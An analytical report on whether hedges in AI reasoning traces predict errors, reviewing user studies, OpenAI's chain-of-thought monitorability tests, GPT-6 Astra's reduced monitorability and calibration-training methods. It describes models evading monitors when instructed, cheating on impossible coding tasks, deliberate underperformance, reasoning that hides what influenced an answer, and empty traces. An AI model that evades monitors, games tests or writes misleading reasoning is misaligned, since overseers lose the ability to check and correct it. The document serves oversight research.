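A hedge can help a reader only if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with short messages from an AI to a human partner, not reasoning traces. The human described a puzzle piece, and the AI picked one from 24 similar pieces, placed it, and reported what it did. The researchers showed recordings of this to 210 people, who took the human partner's role and decided whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

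People who saw the AI's original messages accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves and 79.0% of the right ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57.1% and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. A partner who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can spot the mistake without knowing how confident the AI was.

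The researchers then added hedges to the descriptions in two ways. In one group, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In another, they hedged wherever the model's reported beliefs were spread over many pieces. The table compares each group's acceptance with that of people who saw the same moves described without hedges.

| Type of move | Accepted without hedges | Accepted in the hedged group |
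|---|---|---|
| Answer key: wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Answer key: wrong, no hedge | 51% | 37% |
| Model's beliefs: wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Model's beliefs: right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Model's beliefs: wrong, no hedge | 56% | 62% |

Hedges placed exactly on wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves by about 25 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. People who saw these hedges accepted 36.4% of wrong moves and 73.7% of right ones, about as good a result as when people could see the AI's board. With hedges based on the model's beliefs, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and only 60.1% of right ones. The largest change was on right moves with an unnecessary hedge, but Poelitz and colleagues report that figure only descriptively.

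The study doesn't establish that a missing hedge makes people more trusting. The rise in acceptance of unhedged errors from 56% to 62% is consistent with people taking the missing hedge as reassurance, but it wasn't statistically significant, and acceptance of these errors fell in the group whose hedges came from the answer key.

The model's own hedges were hardly better than random ones. Of the moves they marked, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The model's reported beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this study, which is chance level. The result shows that hedges based on a useless signal don't help. Hedges based on a better signal would presumably produce results between those of the two groups, but nobody in the study saw such hedges.

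### Reading the trace or seeing a score

A developer could show people a calibrated score derived from the trace, such as "70% likely to be correct", instead of the trace itself. People can read a score in seconds without knowing the subject, but it can't show them a particular mistake, such as applying a 20% rise to the wrong price.

The acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues give a rough idea of what reading would have to achieve. People who saw the trace accepted 75% of right answers and rejected 46% of wrong ones. If a fraction p of the answers is right, their share of correct judgements is

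$$0.75\,p + 0.46\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 100 answers each have a score of 70%, and the score is accurate, so 70 are right. Readers with these rates would make about 66 correct judgements, compared with 70 for someone who accepted every answer. Reading the traces beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything only if between about 42% and 65% of the answers are right. These comparisons count both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one, catching 14 of the 30 errors may be worth losing 17 or 18 right answers. The readers' rates would probably also change if they knew the score.

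Experiments on earlier AI systems suggest that confidence scores have limits too. In one by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), described by Poelitz and colleagues, people were more likely to accept recommendations shown with high confidence, but their decisions didn't improve. The cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, so knowing to doubt the AI didn't help them find the right answer. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, adding explanations to confidence scores could make people accept more recommendations without improving their performance. Both results suggest that a low score is most useful when the user has another way to check the answer.

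None of these experiments compared reading a language model's full trace with seeing a calibrated score derived from it. *ReTrace* (2025) asked people to identify the step where the model became confident, but it only compared three ways of displaying the trace. A direct test would assign people to see the answer alone, the answer with its trace, the answer with a score, or the answer with both, with the same answers in every group. It should include a realistic share of wrong answers, since people who expect half of the answers to be wrong may read more suspiciously than ordinary users. It should also record how long each decision takes, because a trace that improves judgement slightly may not be worth several minutes of reading.

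The same comparison is missing for model judges. Tu and colleagues gave them the trace or withheld it, but never replaced it with a score. A score might be safer for a weak judge that accepts 86% of wrong answers after reading the trace, because it would convey some of the trace's evidence without the fluent argument.

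## What developers' evaluations and training choices do to the signal

Developers can read the full traces that most users can't, and their training decisions affect what those traces contain. OpenAI has published detailed tests of how well a monitor can detect particular behaviours from a trace. None of these tests measures how well a trace predicts a wrong answer, but a change that removes evidence of misbehaviour could also remove evidence of error. OpenAI's latest results, for GPT-6 Astra, show such a change.

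### Three kinds of monitorability test

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. One kind, intervention tests, resembles hint experiments. In one such test, a model predicts a patient's diagnosis from case data, with or without one section, such as the laboratory results. A monitor then judges from the model's output whether that section influenced the answer.

Process tests use problems that have only a few known solution methods and answers that are hard to guess. For example, a model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three ways to solve the problem, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from special relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of the three, and the monitor checks whether the trace shows that method.

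Outcome-property tests concern something researchers can check without the trace. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all of the task's tests, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to find evidence of the cheating.

### The scoring rule

The score multiplies the monitor's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases it flags, by its true negative rate (TNR), the share of other cases it leaves unflagged:

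$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.855 (0.90 × 0.95). Flagging at random half the time scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Plain accuracy is misleading when cheating is rare. If a model cheats in 2 of 100 tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but its g-mean² is 0.

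Intervention tests need a different TPR, because nobody knows which answers the added information influenced. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a four-option question. Without a hint, a model guesses and picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The researchers can see only the two totals. With Y = 1 when the model picks the hinted option and X = 1 when the hint is present, the smallest share of those answers that the hint must have caused is

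$$R = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X=1) - P(Y=1 \mid X=0)}{P(Y=1 \mid X=1)} = \frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 0.71.$$

The monitor gets a perfect TPR score if it flags at least 71% of these answers. In the example, the model actually followed the hint in 80 of every 85, so the monitor could miss 20 of those 80 and still get a perfect score. The rule is fair to the monitor, but a high score doesn't mean that nearly every influenced trace shows the influence.

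### Length, reinforcement learning and model size

Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answer. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. This is compatible with the finding that longer traces usually accompany wrong answers, because extra text can give a monitor more evidence of what the model did even when the model is struggling.

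Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with trace length. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at that scale, but they studied only two runs.

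In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI studied model size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. It reported that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation or slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

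Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped the monitor, especially when the model had reasoned little at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, not its new reasoning. This agrees with the injected-reasoning experiments, in which models often gave other explanations for their choices. A developer could similarly ask about weak steps in an answer, though OpenAI didn't test whether doing so helps predict errors.

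### Monitoring without full faithfulness

A monitor can get the information it needs from a trace that leaves out part of the computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the calculation. They add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure, whereas researchers can compare a monitor's prediction with a known outcome.

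The argument also applies to predicting errors, but knowledge the monitor shares with the model helps only if it's correct. A monitor that has learned the same wrong fact as the model can follow every step of the reasoning and still accept the wrong answer.

### Problems with the tests

Random variation can look like a real effect in the intervention tests. The original method kept every question where the added information seemed to have a positive effect, however small. If the true effect is zero, about half the estimates will be positive by chance. The 2026 release uses some runs to decide whether a question qualifies and the rest to calculate its score. With this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance during the o3 run disappeared, because too few questions had a reliable effect for a meaningful score.

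Critics point out that this filtering leaves a different set of questions for each model. When they tried hints on three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, roughly 16 to 24% of questions qualified on two datasets and 3 to 5% on a third. Two models' scores may therefore be based on different questions.

They also found that some of the "impossible" coding tasks were possible. One task limited the program to 96 characters, and a model wrote a valid solution in 93. The test counts this as cheating, so it penalises a monitor that correctly judges the solution honest. In another case, the limit was so low that the model took it for a mistake and raised it. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the instructions allowed.

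Another criticism is that only the outcome-property tests concern harmful behaviour. That matters less for confidence, since the process tests measure whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer. But the process tests leave out every wrong answer, because a model may have chosen a valid method and then made an arithmetic slip, so they can't show whether traces look different when the answer is wrong.

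### How the suite could test confidence

Flaky-tools comes closest to testing confidence. It gives models tasks they can't complete because information or tools are missing, such as a question about a chart whose image has been removed. The monitor has to detect when the model falsely claims success or fails to report the problem. The test resembles the ladder question with missing facts, but it measures whether the model was honest about the task rather than how likely an ordinary answer is to be right.

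A confidence test would be simple to add for questions with known answers. The monitor would see the trace but not the answer key, and would predict whether the answer is wrong. In the SELFDOUBT tests, a crude monitor that flagged every trace with a hedge would have had a true positive rate of about 0.95 and a true negative rate of about 0.30. That gives a g-mean² of about 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from flagging half the traces at random.

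A developer would also need a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict to measure AUROC, calibration and accuracy at several levels of coverage, which g-mean² does not measure. A model could score highly on all 13 existing evaluations even if its traces contained no warning of factual errors.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra respects safety restrictions better overall. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability also declined in ordinary tests without such instructions, which are more relevant to someone judging everyday answers.

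In those tests, monitors that saw only the traces did worse with Astra's than with Sol's at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the relevant evidence, and Astra produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. When longer traces of matched length were compared, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, the prompt includes a patient's own opinion about the diagnosis. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the trace contains what looks like an independent reason for them.

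Although the trace has become less informative, monitors that read only the actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of that improvement came from faults in the tests or in the monitor, but OpenAI considers it real in two cases. One is the patient-opinion test, where Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often. A user who can't see the trace may therefore learn more about what influenced some of Astra's answers.

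Astra can also control the style of its trace much better than earlier models. OpenAI told the models, for example, to use only lowercase letters while reasoning. Astra followed these instructions in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it described a quiet room with a wooden desk before answering correctly. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

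These changes could mislead a program that reads confidence from traces. An empty trace has no hedges and the shortest possible length, so the answer would look highly reliable on both signals, and SELFDOUBT's first stage would accept it automatically. The answer may well be right, since OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. But a rule validated on models with full traces would be accepting the answer only because the model wrote nothing, and OpenAI hasn't reported how accurate Astra's answers are when the trace is empty. A developer should treat an empty trace as missing evidence until tests on that model show otherwise.

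OpenAI hasn't identified the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them. It found that control over the trace and the ability to work without written reasoning both increased during reinforcement learning. The earlier finding that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability may therefore not hold for newer training runs.

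Changes to a model's design could also move reasoning out of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra had alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped Transformer passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more serial computation before it writes the next token. The experts mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, not that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces.

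Researchers have begun to test this kind of design, but their scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score based only on how often the monitor flags influenced answers. Unlike g-mean², it doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every trace would get the maximum score.

### Why rewarding a confident style spoils the signal

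Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Its traces contain unresolved doubts for 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 21 of the 70 right ones. Of the 55 answers whose traces have no such doubts, 49 (89%) are right. The developer then trains the model with a grader that gives higher scores to traces that sound confident. Afterwards, the answers are the same, but doubts remain in the traces for only two wrong answers and two right ones. Of the 96 answers whose traces have no doubts, 68 (71%) are right. That is almost the same as the 70% accuracy across all answers, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the absence of doubt.

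Rewarding hesitation could teach the model to add "I may be wrong" to every trace. Rewarding doubt only when the answer is wrong might produce informative hedges, but the reward would have shaped them, so evidence about hedges from models trained without that reward would no longer apply.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal. It also does not recommend that companies publish raw traces, because public scrutiny could push them to clean up the text. The advice allows exceptions, since rewarding valid reasoning steps, for example, might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

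Developers can also affect the trace without grading it. A length penalty encourages a model to leave out whatever it doesn't need to reach the answer, and a written "not sure" may be among the first things it drops. Guan and colleagues add that rewards for the final answer can also affect the trace, so training a model to give decisive answers could make its reasoning sound more decisive too.

A developer might not notice if training removed honest doubts from a model's trace. Guan and colleagues deliberately penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its trace, and monitorability fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly, possibly because those topics rarely came up in training. None of the evaluations tests confidence, so training that removed honest doubts could leave every score unchanged.

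### Training the confidence figure instead

A developer who wants better confidence estimates can reward the figure that the model states after its reasoning. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, does this with the Brier score. With y for the outcome (1 or 0) and s for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = y - (s-y)^2.$$

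A right answer stated with 80% confidence earns a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, it gets the highest expected reward by stating 60%.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that a system that defers doubtful answers needs good ranking more than good calibration. Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence. A right answer gains a weight and a wrong one loses it, with larger weights for more confident answers. For the answer ranked r out of n, counting up from the least confident, the weight is

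$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{n-j+1}.$$

With five answers, the weights are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. A mistake in the answer the model is surest of counts more than ten times as much as a mistake in the one it is least sure of.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that require combining several facts and are similar to those in its training set. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

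| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Accuracy on the most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error, but the trained model came close to giving the same confidence every time, so its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence averaged 0.45 on questions that all three trained models got right and 0.39 on questions that all three got wrong, compared with 0.89 and 0.52 for the RLSR model.

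Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its confidence less useful for choosing which answers to accept on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. On such questions, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, rose from 0.44 to 0.47 after training on the multi-fact questions and from 0.49 to 0.53 after training on mathematics.

A model held to a strict accuracy target may answer very few questions. Luo and colleagues used 1,272 medical questions to choose a confidence threshold that gave at least 75% accuracy, then applied it to another 1,273. RLSR answered 3.0% of the new questions with 78.9% accuracy (about 30 of 38 right), and RLCR answered 1.4% with 72.2% accuracy (about 13 of 18). One more right answer would have put RLCR above the target, so the test is weak evidence that only RLSR can meet it. With either one, a person would have to handle at least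 97% of the questions.

Both methods reward a number outside the trace, which makes them safer for passive reading than grading the trace's style. But the reward still affects the whole response, so the model may learn to reason differently if that leads to a number that earns more reward. Luo and colleagues also require the model to write a separate analysis of uncertainty before the number, and they don't report whether hedges in the trace predict errors better or worse after training.

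### Penalising performative steps

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) present ProFIL, a training method that aims to remove reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. They use forced answering to find the first point in a trace where the answer is correct, and label every later step performative. They then train a probe to recognise those steps from the activations of a frozen copy of the model. During the model's training, a response gets no reward if the probe's average score is too high, even if the answer is right.

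| Task | Performative rate before | Performative rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Here "before" means the same training without the probe. Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three traces in 500 to none. Only the reduction on the programming task is substantial. They emphasise that the highest accuracy on that task during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the table uses the final test, on which ProFIL solved about four fewer of the 131 problems. A penalty on length made traces shorter but raised the performative rate to 37.4%, so cutting text doesn't by itself remove this kind of repetition.

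A separate judge, GPT-4.1, also found the programming traces less padded. It rated 73% of them fully faithful after training with ProFIL, compared with 49% without it. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to evade the probe. Parekh and Goyal ran each kind of training only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The main danger for confidence comes from how performative steps are defined. The definition depends on when the model first reaches the right answer, which the model doesn't know. If it computes 48 and then checks the sum, the check counts as performative when 48 is correct but not when it is wrong. Training against such checks could make the model check less in both cases. Parekh and Goyal argue that the method preserves self-correction, because steps before the first right answer are never performative. This keeps corrections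 from being labeled performative, but the model may still lose the habit of checking that produces them. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that a badly chosen target could filter out useful uncertainty.

They also found that accuracy was about 33% in the third of programming traces with the most performative text, compared with 9% in the third with the least. They call this text a "confidence ritual". Their definition probably accounts for part of the link, since a trace that never reaches the right answer can't contain performative steps. If the repetition does accompany success, removing it takes away a cue readers could have used. Finding out whether the remaining doubts become more informative would require comparing hedges and correctness before and after the training.

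### Who can read the trace

The companies that train the best-known models can test all of this on raw reasoning traces, but outsiders often can't. When Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with others in late 2025, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a distilled DeepSeek model because those provided full reasoning. They left out the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, which returned only summaries.

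Even specialist evaluators can have limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its traces on only two. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it used the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra wrote about being tested. An outside group without Sol's traces can't check whether hedges became less informative between Sol and Astra.

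Hedge counts in summaries of the reasoning add little information beyond length, and a user who sees no reasoning can't tell whether the trace was empty or the product withheld it. A company could avoid both problems by calculating a confidence score from the raw trace and publishing only the score, along with how well calibrated it was on recent questions. The company would have to keep the score out of the training reward for the trace, or the model could learn to write whatever raises the score.
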